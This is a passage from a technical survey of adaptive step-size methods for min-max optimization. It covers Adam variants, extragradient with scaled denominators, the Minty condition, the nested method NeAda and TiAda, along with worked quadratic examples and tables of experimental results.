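where vₜ is Adam's second moment. This quantity never falls, and λ = 0 gives AMSGrad. A larger λ makes it rise more slowly, which allows longer steps.

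Under the Minty condition and similar boundedness assumptions, ADAM³ needs on the order of δ⁻⁴ gradient evaluations to reach accuracy δ. This guarantee applies to the ordinary gradient norm because the method's denominators can't exceed the gradient bound. However, the minibatch size must grow like 1/δ², and the momentum parameter β must shrink geometrically toward zero, so momentum has almost no effect for most of the run.

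Barazandeh and colleagues demonstrate Adam's failure on a small noisy problem, f = x² − y² + 0.01xy + s(x − y), where s is 1010 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise. The solution is near (−168, −170). ADAM³ finds it within 10 million steps, but simultaneous Adam does not. However, they set β to zero and ρ to about 10⁻⁶, so Adam is close to the sign update. Two-thirds of the samples push both variables toward −0.5, so Adam should end up there. Reddi and colleagues showed the same failure in minimization, and here it happens to each player separately. Because the players hardly interact, we learn little from the example about min-max problems in particular.

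ADAM³ also had a higher Inception Score than Optimistic AdaGrad throughout 40,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Barazandeh and colleagues report a single parameter setting and no comparison with ordinary Adam.

### Denominators that rise and fall

Beznosikov, Alanov and colleagues (2022), in *On Scaled Methods for Saddle Point Problems*, proved convergence for extragradient with the denominators of RMSProp and Adam, which can decrease from one step to the next. Their method has no first moment. At each step it updates the second moment v with a separate minibatch, sets each denominator to the larger of √v and ε, and uses the same denominators in both halves of the extragradient step. The step size h can be at most ε/(4L).

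The proof rests on two bounds. If no gradient is longer than Γ, then every denominator lies between ε and Γ. And no denominator can rise much in a single step, which follows from writing a difference of square roots as

√vₜ₊₁ − √vₜ = (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ) / (√vₜ₊₁ + √vₜ)

The numerator is at most (1 − ρ)Γ², because the new squared gradient has weight 1 − ρ. Because of the floor, the two denominators sum to at least 2ε. A denominator therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + (1 − ρ)C per step, where C = Γ²/(2ε²).

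Each bracket in the telescoping sum is then at most (1 − ρ)C times the weighted distance. The brackets no longer cancel, but the proof still works if ρ is close enough to 1. For convex-concave and Minty problems, Beznosikov and colleagues require 1 − ρ to be at most 1/(CT). Adam's denominators then behave almost like constants, because none can grow over T steps by more than a factor of (1 + 1/T)^T, which is less than 2.72.

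This condition is far from normal practice. If ε is a tenth of the gradient bound, C is 50, and 1 − ρ must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a run of 10,000 steps. The second moment's memory is then at least 500,000 steps, 50 times the length of the run. When f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, the condition doesn't depend on T, but 1 − ρ can be at most about (ε/Γ)³/(4κ) at the largest allowed step size. For κ = 100 and the same ε, that is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. At Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, both limits would be much smaller still.

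Scaling also worsens the guaranteed rate. The coordinate with the smallest denominator limits h, so a coordinate with a denominator of Γ has an effective step size of only ε/(4LΓ). The table shows the resulting number of steps without noise, ignoring constants. In the first row, δ is the squared distance to the solution.

| Problem | Plain extragradient | RMSProp denominators | Adam denominators |
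|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex-strongly concave | κ log(1/δ) | (Γ/ε) κ log(1/δ) | 1/δ |
| Convex-concave | 1/δ | (Γ/ε)/δ | 1/δ² |
| Minty condition | 1/δ² | (Γ/ε)²/δ² | 1/δ⁴ |

The Adam column also leaves out powers of Γ/ε. Adam's rates are worse because its bias correction makes the denominators change quickly at the start. In the last two rows, most of this difference comes from a loose estimate. With ρ = 1 − 1/T, the new squared gradient has a weight of at most about 1.6/(t + 1) at step t. These weights add up to order log T, while the published rates correspond to a total of order √T. Using the smaller total in Beznosikov and colleagues' theorem brings Adam's rates back to 1/δ and 1/δ², up to logarithmic factors and powers of Γ/ε.

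Even then, the guarantees are no better than those for plain extragradient, so they show only that Adam's scaling doesn't prevent convergence under these restrictions, not why it helps in practice.

Beznosikov and colleagues also trained residual GANs on CIFAR-10 for 500,000 steps, with β = 0, ρ = 0.999 and five discriminator updates per generator update. The table shows the mean FID over five runs, with and without weight averaging.

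| Method | No average | Moving average | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 14.5 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| RMSProp with extragradient | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Adam | 14.6 | 12.3 | 10.9 |
| Adam with extragradient | 14.4 | 12.9 | 11.1 |

With β = 0, RMSProp and Adam differ only in bias correction, so we would expect their scores to be similar. The extragradient step doubles the number of gradients but made little difference, and weight averaging helped far more. Gidel and colleagues saw a clearer benefit from extrapolation, but at β = 0.5, where there is more outward drift to correct.

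The runs don't test the theorem. A ρ of 0.999 gives a memory of 1,000 steps, while the theorem would need at least 250,000 for a run of this length. The generator and discriminator also had separate losses, so the game wasn't zero-sum.

The same analysis covers OASIS and AdaHessian, which take their denominators from estimates of each player's own curvature. For these methods, it doesn't require bounded gradients, but Γ grows with the square root of the number of variables. OASIS reached an FID of 15.8 without averaging, close to Adam's, while AdaHessian did much worse, at 39.5.

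### The Minty condition and neural networks

These papers' guarantees for nonconvex problems all depend on the Minty condition. Liu and colleagues support it by citing studies of stochastic gradient descent on neural networks, but those studies concern minimization, and even there the condition can't hold globally for most networks. In minimization, it implies that the loss never falls along a straight line leading away from the solution w⋆. Swapping two hidden units of w⋆ gives different weights with the same loss, so the loss would have to be constant on the line between them. At the midpoint the two units are identical, so a single unit could replace them. The condition therefore fails whenever a network with one fewer unit can't match the loss at w⋆.

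A very small GAN also violates this condition. Let the real data have mean 0 and variance 1, let the generator multiply standard normal noise by x, and let the discriminator return y times the square of its input. The Wasserstein objective is f = y(1 − x²). Its only stationary points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both saddle points, and any z⋆ that satisfied the condition would have to be one of them. For z⋆ = (1, 0), the inner product of F(z) with z − z⋆ is −y(x − 1)², which is negative whenever y is positive and x isn't 1. The condition fails for (−1, 0) in the same way.

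Extragradient still converges on this problem from starting points near (1, 0), because the objective there is approximately −2(x − 1)y, a shifted and rescaled version of xy. The condition is sufficient for convergence but far from necessary. A one-sided version, which constrains only one player's gradient, is less demanding.

### Attractors without stationary points

Small violations of the Minty condition can change where a method ends up. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) studies methods whose step sizes decrease to zero, including GDA, extragradient, the optimistic update and their alternating versions. The extragradient correction shrinks along with the step size, so in the long run all of these methods follow the same path as GDA with infinitely small steps. On xy that path is a circle, and even a tiny correction determines whether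 the method converges. But if a problem's paths have an attractor, a set that draws in every path starting nearby, all of these methods are likely to converge to it when they start close enough, even if it contains no stationary point.

Their first example adds a small term to xy:

f = xy + 0.01(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

With infinitely small steps, the squared distance from the origin changes at a rate of 0.02(y² − y⁴). On a circle of radius R, the average of y² is R²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3R⁴/8. These averages are equal when R² = 4/3, so the players drift toward this radius from either side and settle into a cycle near R = 1.15, although the only stationary point is the origin. The Minty condition fails only slightly here, since the inner product of F(z) with z never drops below −0.0025.

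On this example, extragradient's inward pull is proportional to h², where h is the step size, and the outward push from the added term is proportional to h. For a constant h above 0.01, the inward pull is stronger and extragradient converges to the origin, while for a smaller h it ends up on a cycle.

In the second example the stationary point is stable, but it still can be hard to reach:

f = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), where φ(s) = s²/4 − s⁴/2 + s⁶/6

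The stationary point is near (0.08, 0.4). It is surrounded by an unstable cycle that repels players who approach from outside. Noise can also push players out from inside this cycle. In both cases, a second cycle then attracts them. Hsieh and colleagues also ran Adam and other adaptive methods on the two examples, and none of the methods solved either one.

Neither example has a local Nash equilibrium. At both stationary points, f curves upward in y, so the max player can increase f by moving a short distance. The examples therefore prove that a method can miss every stationary point, but not that it can miss a good solution. Hsieh and colleagues left open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training.

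Hardness results rule out a general remedy, whatever denominators a method uses. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that finding an approximate local solution of a smooth problem is PPAD-complete when linear constraints tie the players' variables together. This makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Any method that uses only function values and gradients needs, in the worst case, a number of queries exponential in the dimension, in 1/δ or in one of the problem's constants. Bernasconi and Castiglioni later proved PPAD-hardness when each player has separate constraints.

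### Weaker conditions

The weak Minty condition allows the inner product of F(z) with z − z⋆ to be as low as −c‖F(z)‖² for a small constant c. Hsieh and colleagues' first example satisfies it with c = 0.01. Extragradient reaches the stationary point of this example when its step size is above the same value, 0.01, because the trial step has to be long enough to outweigh the violation. This is a problem for AdaGrad-type methods because the telescoping sum relies on their steps shrinking, and under persistent noise the steps eventually become shorter than any fixed threshold.

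Choudhury (2025), in *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization*, develops two kinds of adaptive step for extragradient. One takes an ordinary trial step from z to z′ and then sets the size of the real step to

⟨F(z′), z − z′⟩ / ‖F(z′)‖²

This choice moves z onto the plane through z′ perpendicular to F(z′). On a convex-concave problem, the solution can't lie on the same side of that plane as z, so the move brings z closer to the solution. On xy, a trial step of size h followed by this real step divides the squared distance to the solution by 1 + h², just as the implicit step does, so the players converge for every h. In general, the trial step still has to meet a condition, which a line search can enforce without the user knowing L. Choudhury proves convergence for convex-concave problems and has versions for noisy gradients.

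The other kind is for problems whose gradient can change faster where it is larger, so no single constant L bounds how fast it changes. The step size is 1/(c₀ + c₁‖F(z)‖^a), with constants that depend on the problem, so it is smaller where the gradient is larger. Under the weak Minty condition, Choudhury proves that this method converges from starting points close enough to a solution. Both rules give all coordinates the same step size, so the relative weights in the distance never change, but they lose Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate.

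## A quadratic problem that Adam cannot balance, and the nested method NeAda

In nonconvex-strongly-concave problems, convergence can depend on how fast one player moves relative to the other. A GDA step in x is guaranteed to decrease the worst-case value Φ(x) only if y is close enough to its best response y⋆(x). The x-gradient that GDA uses differs from the gradient of Φ by at most the smoothness constant κμ times the distance from y to y⋆(x), where μ is the strong-concavity constant.

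Each step in x moves the best response by up to κ times the length of the step, while a gradient step in y may close only a fraction hᵧμ of the distance between y and the best response. If x keeps moving, this distance settles where the two effects balance, at about κ/(rμ) times the length of the x-gradient, where r = hᵧ/hₓ is the step-size ratio. The resulting error in the x-gradient can be up to κ²/r times the gradient's length, so r has to exceed κ² to keep the error smaller than the gradient.

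This is a worst-case estimate, but the standard guarantee uses a ratio of the same order. Lin and colleagues prove that GDA with r of order κ² finds a δ-stationary point of Φ using on the order of κ²/δ² gradient evaluations, or κ³/δ⁴ with noisy gradients. For κ = 100, the min player's step size is then about 10,000 times smaller than the max player's.

*Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Doan, 2021) uses ratios of the same order for infinitely small steps. The proofs treat the slow player x as fixed while y settles, and then follow x. They combine the two in a single quantity that falls over time, the min player's remaining progress plus a weighted measure of how much the max player could still gain.

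### A quadratic with an exact threshold

Yang and colleagues found a problem simple enough to show exactly which ratios fail:

f(x, y) = −½y² + Lxy − ½L²x²

Here L is a positive number that sets how strongly the players interact, not the smoothness constant. The function equals −½(y − Lx)², so it depends only on u = y − Lx. The max player's best response is y = Lx, which makes u zero, while the min player lowers f by pushing u away from zero. The x-gradient is Lu and the y-gradient is −u, so the stationary points are exactly the points on the line y = Lx. The condition number κ is L² when L is at least 1.

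A GDA step changes x by −hₓLu and y by −rhₓu. Substituting both into y − Lx shows that the step multiplies u by

1 + hₓ(L² − r)

If r is below L², u grows at every step, however small the step size, and if r equals L², u stays constant. If r is above L², u shrinks as long as hₓ(r − L²) is less than 2. Extragradient doesn't prevent the growth when r is below L², because it multiplies u by 1 + q + q², which is above 1 since q = hₓ(L² − r) is positive.

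The threshold contains L twice, for two different reasons. The min player's gradient is L times as large as the max player's, and every unit that x moves shifts the best response by L units. Separate adaptive step sizes remove only the first of these. Suppose both players use the same β and ρ and start their moments at zero, as they usually do. The min player's second moment is then always L² times the max player's, so its denominator is L times as large. With β = 0 and a negligible ε, the multiplier becomes

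1 + (hₓ/√v)(L − r)

where v is the max player's second moment. The threshold falls from L² to L, but it doesn't disappear, because neither player's denominator contains any information about how far the best response moves.

Momentum doesn't change this threshold. For any β, u follows the same path as a single copy of Adam applied to ½u² with step size hₓ(r − L). This copy minimizes ½u² when r is above L, but ascends it when r is below L because the step size is then negative.

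The table shows u for L = 2, where the thresholds are 4 for GDA and 2 for Adam. The players start at x = 0, y = 1 with hₓ = 0.1, and Adam uses its default β and ρ.

| Method | r | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.331 |
| GDA | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Adam | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.200 | 1.300 |
| Adam | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.702 |

In the first GDA step, x moves from 0 to −0.2, which shifts the best response from 0 to −0.4. With r = 3, y moves only 0.3 in the same direction, so it ends up farther from its best response than before. With r = 5, it moves 0.5 and ends up closer. Adam's first step moves x by only 0.1 and the best response by 0.2, so r = 3 is enough to bring y closer, but r = 1 is not.

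Below the threshold, the methods diverge at different speeds. With GDA and r = 3, u reaches about 14,000 after 100 steps. Adam with r = 1 moves away by 0.1 to 0.2 per step. With AdaGrad, u grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, because the growing denominators slow it down. Returning the average or the best point of the run doesn't help, because u never changes sign or gets smaller.

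Whatever ratio r the user chooses, Adam, AdaGrad and AMSGrad all fail on this function when L is at least r, even with exact gradients and an easy problem for the max player. With equal step sizes (r = 1), they fail whenever L is at least 1. None of them is therefore parameter-agnostic on nonconvex-strongly-concave problems. They also sometimes need a higher ratio than GDA. For L = 0.5, GDA needs r above 0.25, but the adaptive methods need r above 0.5.

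### Is the example too special?

The example's worst-case value Φ(x) is zero for every x, so all values of x are equally good, and a user could solve the problem by freezing x and letting y converge. This is one reason to doubt the example, since failure on it might be weak evidence of failure on problems where some values of x are better than others.

Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, prove that GDA has the same trouble on a problem without this defect. With μ scaled to 1 and κ at least 2, their function is

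f(x, y) = −½y² + κxy − ½κx²

Now Φ(x) = ½(κ² − κ)x², which has a single minimum at zero, and the origin is the only equilibrium. The matrix that turns the players' position into their direction of movement, with the max player's row multiplied by r, is

[κ, −κ; rκ, −r]

The diagonal entries add up to κ − r, which is also the sum of the eigenvalues. If r is below κ, at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part, and GDA moves away from the origin for any step size. At r = κ, both eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so GDA spirals outward as it does on xy.

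They also prove that with r = 2κ, GDA converges to any point where f curves downward in y and Φ curves upward in x, provided it starts close enough to that point. Any ratio r = cκ with a fixed c > 1 would also be enough. For κ = 100, r = 2κ is 200, far below the 10,000 in Lin and colleagues' guarantee, although that guarantee holds from any starting point.

The theorem covers GDA but not Adam. For the sign update, which Adam approaches as its step size shrinks with β and ρ fixed, we can work out the threshold directly. In the limit of small steps, y moves r times as fast as x, and each player changes direction when its own gradient changes sign. If r is between 1 and κ, the players circle the origin, and each half-turn multiplies their distance from it by

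(κ − r)(r + 1) / ((κ + r)(r − 1))

This factor is below 1 exactly when r is above √κ. For κ = 4, it is 2.3 at r = 1.5 and 0.29 at r = 3. If r is 1 or less, y never catches up and both players diverge to infinity. The threshold √κ is the same as for Yang and colleagues' function, where L = √κ, so a flat Φ does not cause the failure.

Each problem has a suitable ratio of step sizes, but the range of suitable ratios varies between problems. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves that every strict local minmax equilibrium is stable for GDA over a range of finite ratios, and that other stationary points are unstable over a range of finite ratios. With a ratio in the right range, GDA therefore converges only to these equilibria, which equal step sizes don't guarantee.

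Choosing a very large ratio r to be safe slows training. Li, Farnia and colleagues ran GDA on random quadratics with κ = 100 and four variables per player. Convergence slowed as r rose above 2κ. In one run at r = 2κ², x hardly moved for the first 1,000 steps while y climbed toward its best response. With a ratio well below 2κ, GDA converged fastest on one quadratic and diverged on another.

They also used plain simultaneous GDA to train Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Equal step sizes of 0.001 worked well. Reducing the generator's step size by a factor of 10 or 100 slowed training and gave a worse final result. The thresholds above therefore describe the hardest problems in the class, and a particular network may need a much smaller ratio.

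### Solving for y before moving x

An older remedy is to take several steps in y for every step in x, as early Wasserstein GANs did with five discriminator updates per generator update. A fixed number of steps has the same weakness as a fixed ratio. On Yang and colleagues' quadratic, k gradient steps in y multiply u by (1 − hᵧ)ᵏ, and the following step in x multiplies it by 1 + hₓL². With both step sizes at 0.1 and five steps in y, u shrinks by 17% per round when L = 2 but grows by 12% when L = 3.

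Yang and colleagues' solution is NeAda, short for nested adaptive, in which the work on y increases as training continues. In round t, the version they analyze does the following:

1. Hold x fixed and run an adaptive method on y, starting from the last y, until a stopping rule applies.
2. Compute the x-gradient g at the new y, averaged over a minibatch of M samples.
3. Add the squared length of g to a running sum v.
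4. Move x to x − hg/√v.

Lines 3 and 4 are AdaGrad with one denominator for all coordinates. The first stopping rule is for exact gradients and ends the inner loop once the squared length of the y-gradient is at most 1/t. (If y has constraints, the rule uses the length of a projected gradient step.) The second rule is for noisy gradients and ends the loop after t steps, because a small measured gradient could be due to noise.

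The 1/t in the first rule keeps the total error small. Strong concavity bounds the distance from y to its best response by a multiple of the y-gradient's length, and this distance bounds the error in the x-gradient. The squared error in round t is therefore at most of order 1/t, and the sum over T rounds is at most of order log T. With a total error of this size, AdaGrad still reduces the average squared x-gradient at a rate of 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed tolerance, the error would not shrink to zero. Earlier nested methods use δ, μ and the smoothness constant to set the tolerance or the number of inner steps in advance. NeAda doesn't require the user to know these values.

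The theorem holds for any positive h and any positive starting value of v, and it doesn't require bounded gradients. NeAda finds a point where the x-gradient is at most δ and y is within δ of its best response, using on the order of δ⁻² gradient evaluations when gradients are exact and δ⁻⁴ when they are noisy. Both rates are the best possible in δ up to logarithmic factors, and NeAda was the first method to reach them on these problems without knowing the problem's constants.

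These totals depend on the inner-loop method, which also has to work when μ is unknown. For exact gradients, gradient ascent with a line search is enough. For noisy gradients, the theorem requires the squared distance to the best response to fall like 1/k after k inner steps, which a few specialized methods achieve under extra assumptions. Yang and colleagues also analyze a simpler option, AdaGrad with denominator vᵃ instead of √v. With a = 1 it converges quickly, but the user has to know μ and a bound on the gradients to set the step size. With a below 1 the user needs neither, but the error falls like 1/kᵃ, slightly slower than the theorem requires.

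The proof covers AdaGrad in the outer loop, but not Adam. NeAda can also use Adam for both players, as it does in several of the experiments. Yang and colleagues left this version out of the analysis because Adam can fail even in minimization.

### Experiments with NeAda

On the quadratic with L = 2, the ordinary methods failed at exactly the predicted ratios, up to 4 for GDA and up to 2 for Adam, AMSGrad and AdaGrad. The nested versions moved toward the stationary line at every ratio, but not always quickly. When Li, Yang and He (2022) repeated the test in *TiAda*, NeAda with AdaGrad was still converging slowly after 2,000 iterations at ratios of 1 and 2.

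A second test used noisy gradients and two variables per player. The objective added x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ − ½(y₁² + y₂²) to the McCormick function of x, a standard test function that includes a sine term and (x₁ − x₂)². Adam, AMSGrad and GDA all failed to converge at r = 0.01. GDA converged once r reached 0.03, but Adam and AMSGrad kept diverging until r reached 0.05. NeAda converged at every ratio tested.

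This test doesn't isolate the time-scale problem, since GDA may have failed only because the min player's step size was too large. Yang and colleagues kept hᵧ at 0.01 and changed r through hₓ, so r = 0.01 means hₓ = 1. The term (x₁ − x₂)² has a curvature of 4 in one direction, so gradient descent on x diverges for any hₓ above 0.5, even with y fixed. That limit corresponds to r = 0.02, close to where GDA began to converge.

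The main application was a form of distributionally robust optimization that Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi introduced in 2018. The min player trains a classifier's weights, while the max player perturbs each training input to maximize the loss minus γ times the squared size of the perturbation, with γ = 1.3. If γ is large enough, the problem is strongly concave in y. NeAda used Adam for both players. Yang and colleagues compared it with a baseline in which Adam took 15 steps in y per step in x, because 15 inner steps gave much better accuracy than one. The baseline was therefore a nested method with a fixed inner loop rather than Adam-DA.

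The first dataset had 10,000 random points in the plane for training and 4,000 for testing, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle of radius √2, with points near the circle left out. Accuracy was measured on inputs altered by the fast gradient sign method, which moves each coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. With step sizes hₓ = 0.01 and hᵧ = 0.08, both methods did well, and NeAda reached a higher accuracy sooner. With both step sizes at 0.01, NeAda kept its accuracy while Adam's fell to about 68%.

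Yang and colleagues attribute Adam's drop to overfitting, since its training loss was lower with equal step sizes. But in a min-max problem, a lower loss can also mean that the max player is doing badly. Adam moves each coordinate by about hᵧ per step, so 15 steps can change an input coordinate by only about 0.15 when hᵧ is 0.01, compared with 1.2 when hᵧ is 0.08. If each inner loop starts from the original inputs, the classifier with equal step sizes was trained only on weak perturbations. NeAda's longer inner loops would avoid this problem.

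On MNIST, with a small convolutional network, NeAda was more accurate than Adam at all three attack strengths when both methods used the same pair of step sizes. Making the minimization and maximization step sizes equal lowered both methods' accuracy, but NeAda's fell less, most clearly when the attack changed each pixel by 0.1. These results support the claim that NeAda is less sensitive to the step-size ratio. They don't test the theorem, because it concerns gradients when NeAda uses AdaGrad, and these experiments measured accuracy with Adam.

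### What the inner loop costs

Li, Yang and He, who developed NeAda, list three drawbacks of the method. With noisy gradients, the inner loop in round t takes t steps even if y is already close to its best response, so many of those steps may be wasted. NeAda also needs minibatches of order δ⁻² to reach its best rate. Finally, it uses different stopping rules for exact and noisy gradients, so the user must know which kind the problem has.

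The minibatches are large because the inner loops grow. For x alone, the guarantee depends only on the total number of samples, M times T, which must be of order δ⁻⁴. With M = 1, that would take δ⁻⁴ rounds and about δ⁻⁸ inner-loop steps in total. Setting M = δ⁻² reduces these to δ⁻² rounds and δ⁻⁴ steps. For δ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, this means 10,000 rounds with minibatches of 10,000 samples. The inner loops take about 50 million steps in total, including 10,000 in the last round.

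Not knowing the constants may also require more computation on badly conditioned problems. With exact gradients, the bound on the number of rounds grows like κ⁴, while Lin and colleagues' bound for GDA with a suitable ratio grows like κ². These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

Later methods avoid running the inner loop to a set accuracy. *Line-search and Adaptive Step Sizes for Nonconvex-strongly-concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) gives a parameter-free version of GDA that estimates 1/μ during the run and doubles the estimate whenever a test fails. The test needs second-derivative information, which takes about as much computation as one more gradient. TiAda takes one step per player and uses the max player's gradients to limit the min player's step size.

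## TiAda and its successors: linking the two players' step sizes

Before TiAda, other adaptive methods with one step per player had convergence proofs, but users had to work out the step-size ratio from constants they rarely know.

### Adaptive methods that need the problem's constants

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Convergence Analysis for Algorithms of the Adam Family and Beyond*, studied a family of methods that includes Adam and AMSGrad. They treat the first moment m as an estimate of the true gradient. Suppose x moves a distance d per step, the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and its noise has variance σ². The mean squared error of m then settles at no more than about

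2(1 − β)σ² + L²d²/(1 − β)²

The first term is leftover noise. The second arises because the average includes gradients computed at earlier values of x. With β very close to 1 and a small enough step size, both terms are small, and Adam converges in minimization for any ρ, at the same rate as stochastic gradient descent. This is compatible with the examples on which Adam fails for every fixed β and ρ, because Guo and colleagues choose β after they know the noise and the target accuracy δ.

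In their min-max method, PDAda, x takes Adam-type steps with this large β, while y takes plain gradient steps without momentum. On nonconvex-strongly-concave problems, PDAda needs on the order of κ³/δ⁴ samples to find a δ-stationary point of Φ, and it does not need large minibatches. Large momentum is harmful on the game xy, but here x moves so slowly that the method comes close to minimizing Φ, and averaging gradients helps in minimization.

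The required settings are extreme. For δ = 0.01 and σ = 1, 1 − β can be at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the first moment averages over about 400,000 steps instead of Adam's usual ten. The max player's step size hᵧ depends on μ, L, σ and δ, and the min player's step size hₓ must be smaller than hᵧ by a factor of order κ². The proof also allows for an Adam scaling factor, 1/(√v + ε), as large as 1/ε. If no gradient entry exceeds 1, choosing ε = 10⁻⁸ lowers the upper limit on hₓ by a further factor of at least 10¹². Guo and colleagues found the step sizes for their experiments by search.

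Li and colleagues point out that Huang and Huang's AdaGDA (2021), which also takes one adaptive step per player, has the same limitation. Its guarantee holds only for step sizes chosen with knowledge of the problem's constants.

### TiAda's update

TiAda replaces this knowledge with a rule that connects the two step sizes. Each round has four parts:

1. Compute the gradients gₓ and gᵧ at the current point, from minibatches if the problem is noisy.
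2. Add ‖gₓ‖² to a running sum vₓ and ‖gᵧ‖² to a running sum vᵧ.
3. Move x to x − hₓ gₓ / max(vₓ, vᵧ)^p.
4. Move y to y + hᵧ gᵧ / vᵧ^q, and project it back onto its domain if necessary.

AdaGrad with a separate denominator for each player would divide by √vₓ and √vᵧ. TiAda instead uses exponents p above ½ and q below ½, and its denominator for x also depends on the max player's gradients. Li and colleagues used p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 in all their main experiments.

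Now divide the effective step size of y by that of x:

(hᵧ / vᵧ^q) / (hₓ / max(vₓ, vᵧ)^p) = r max(vₓ, vᵧ)^p / vᵧ^q ≥ r vᵧ^(p−q)

Because p is larger than q and vᵧ never falls, this lower bound on the ratio can only rise. As long as y stays away from its best response, its gradients keep adding to vᵧ, and the ratio eventually passes the problem's threshold. If vᵧ levels off before then, the y-gradients must have become negligible, so y is already close to its best response.

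Because x's denominator uses the maximum of vₓ and vᵧ, x takes an ordinary AdaGrad-like step when vₓ is larger. When vᵧ is larger, which suggests that the max player is still far from its optimum, x's step is multiplied by (vₓ/vᵧ)^p, which slows x while the max player catches up.

### Two stages on the quadratic

On Yang and colleagues' quadratic with L = 2, y's distance from its best response is |u|, where u = y − 2x. The x-gradient is 2u and the y-gradient is −u, so vₓ is always four times vᵧ if both sums start near zero. The maximum is therefore always vₓ, and only the difference between the exponents can help.

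With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the effective ratio is r(4vᵧ)^0.6/vᵧ^0.4, or about 2.3 r vᵧ^0.2. On this problem u shrinks only when the ratio exceeds 4, which happens once vᵧ passes 16/r⁵. AdaGrad uses ½ for both exponents, so its effective ratio stays at 2r.

The table shows the result when x starts at 1, y starts at 0.01 and hᵧ = 0.2, the values that Li and colleagues used. The figures come from following u through the update, and the larger ones are approximate.

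| r | vᵧ needed | Steps until u shrinks | Largest size of u | Fastest later shrinkage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.98% |
| 1/2 | 512 | 40 | 3.8 | 0.24% |
| 1/5 | 50,000 | 290 | 14.5 | 0.04% |

AdaGrad diverges in all three rows. Li and colleagues plot the case r = 1/5 and describe two stages. In Stage I, the gradients grow while the ratio rises toward its threshold. In Stage II, the ratio has reached that threshold and the gradients fall.

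A poor starting ratio also slows down Stage II. By the time the ratio is right, the large gradients of Stage I have enlarged both denominators, which never shrink. TiAda still converges for every r, but starting with r = 1/5 instead of 1 eventually makes its steps reduce u about 25 times more slowly.

The gap between p and q determines how long Stage I lasts. Li and colleagues tested this with r = 1/20 and values of p from 0.59 to 0.62, setting q to 1 − p. The gradients kept growing for longer when both exponents were closer to ½, because the sum vᵧ has to reach a higher threshold. That threshold is about 2.4 million when p = 0.62 and about 400 million when p = 0.59.

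### Guarantees and assumptions

Li and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the average squared gradient of both players over T steps falls like 1/T for any exponents with 0 < q < p < 1. TiAda therefore reaches accuracy δ within O(δ⁻²) steps, without the logarithmic factor in NeAda's bound.

Their proof combines two inequalities. One says that Φ falls during the run, apart from an error that depends on the y-gradients. The other says that the y-gradients stay small if x moves slowly. When vₓ is the larger sum, combining them gives roughly

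vₓ^(1−p) ≤ C + C′ vₓ^(1−2p+q)

where C and C′ depend on the problem and the initial step sizes. Since p is larger than q, the power on the right is smaller than the one on the left, so vₓ can't grow forever. A bounded sum of squared gradients means that their average falls like 1/T. The maximum matters in the second inequality, which contains the factor vᵧ^q/max(vₓ, vᵧ)^(2p). This factor is never larger than vₓ^(q−2p), whereas dividing by vₓ^(2p) alone would leave vᵧ^q without a limit.

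The constants in TiAda's bound can be very large. Zhang, Xu and Aybat (2024), in *AGDA+*, calculate that the bound scales as κ¹⁰/δ², where κ is the condition number. GDA with a suitable step-size ratio needs only κ²/δ². The exponent of 10 is plausible for p − q = 0.2, because a ratio of κ² then requires vᵧ to reach about κ¹⁰. But the bound describes the worst case, and on the quadratic above, where κ = L², the required vᵧ grows only like κ² for a given r.

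With noisy gradients, the bound on the average squared gradient has terms of order T^(p−1) and T^(−q), which fall more slowly the further the exponents are from ½. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, both terms are T^(−0.4), so reaching accuracy δ takes on the order of δ⁻⁵ steps, or 10 billion for δ = 0.01, ignoring constants. Exponents close to ½ reduce this to nearly δ⁻⁴, or 100 million, but make Stage I longer. The minibatch size can stay fixed, and the user doesn't have to specify whether the gradients are noisy. If x uses only its own sum, as it must when one player has no access to the other's gradients, the guaranteed number of steps rises to about δ⁻⁶.

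The noisy result also assumes bounded gradients, a bounded Φ and second derivatives that don't change too fast. A more restrictive assumption, needed even without noise, is that y's best response to every x lies inside y's domain, not on its boundary. At a boundary solution, where the y-gradient needn't be zero, vᵧ would keep growing as AdaGrad's sum does. Since x's step size depends on the larger of vₓ and vᵧ, x's steps would then keep shrinking too, even though y is already at its best response.

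This assumption excludes some familiar problems, such as Wasserstein GANs that keep the discriminator's weights within fixed limits. Their objective is linear in the last layer's weights, so its maximum lies on the boundary. Li and colleagues suggest that Bach and Levy's step size, which stops shrinking once the players stop moving, could remove the need for the assumption.

D-AdaST (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends TiAda to data spread over several machines. If each machine used only its own sum, the steps might not cancel when the gradients do. For example, gradients of 1 and −1 on two machines average to zero, but dividing them by 1 and 2 gives an average step of 1/4. D-AdaST has the machines share their sums so that their denominators converge to the same value. According to the comparison in *Orthogonal Updates for the Win* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), D-AdaST's convergence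 rate matches TiAda's up to logarithmic factors.

### Replacing the sums with Adam's averages

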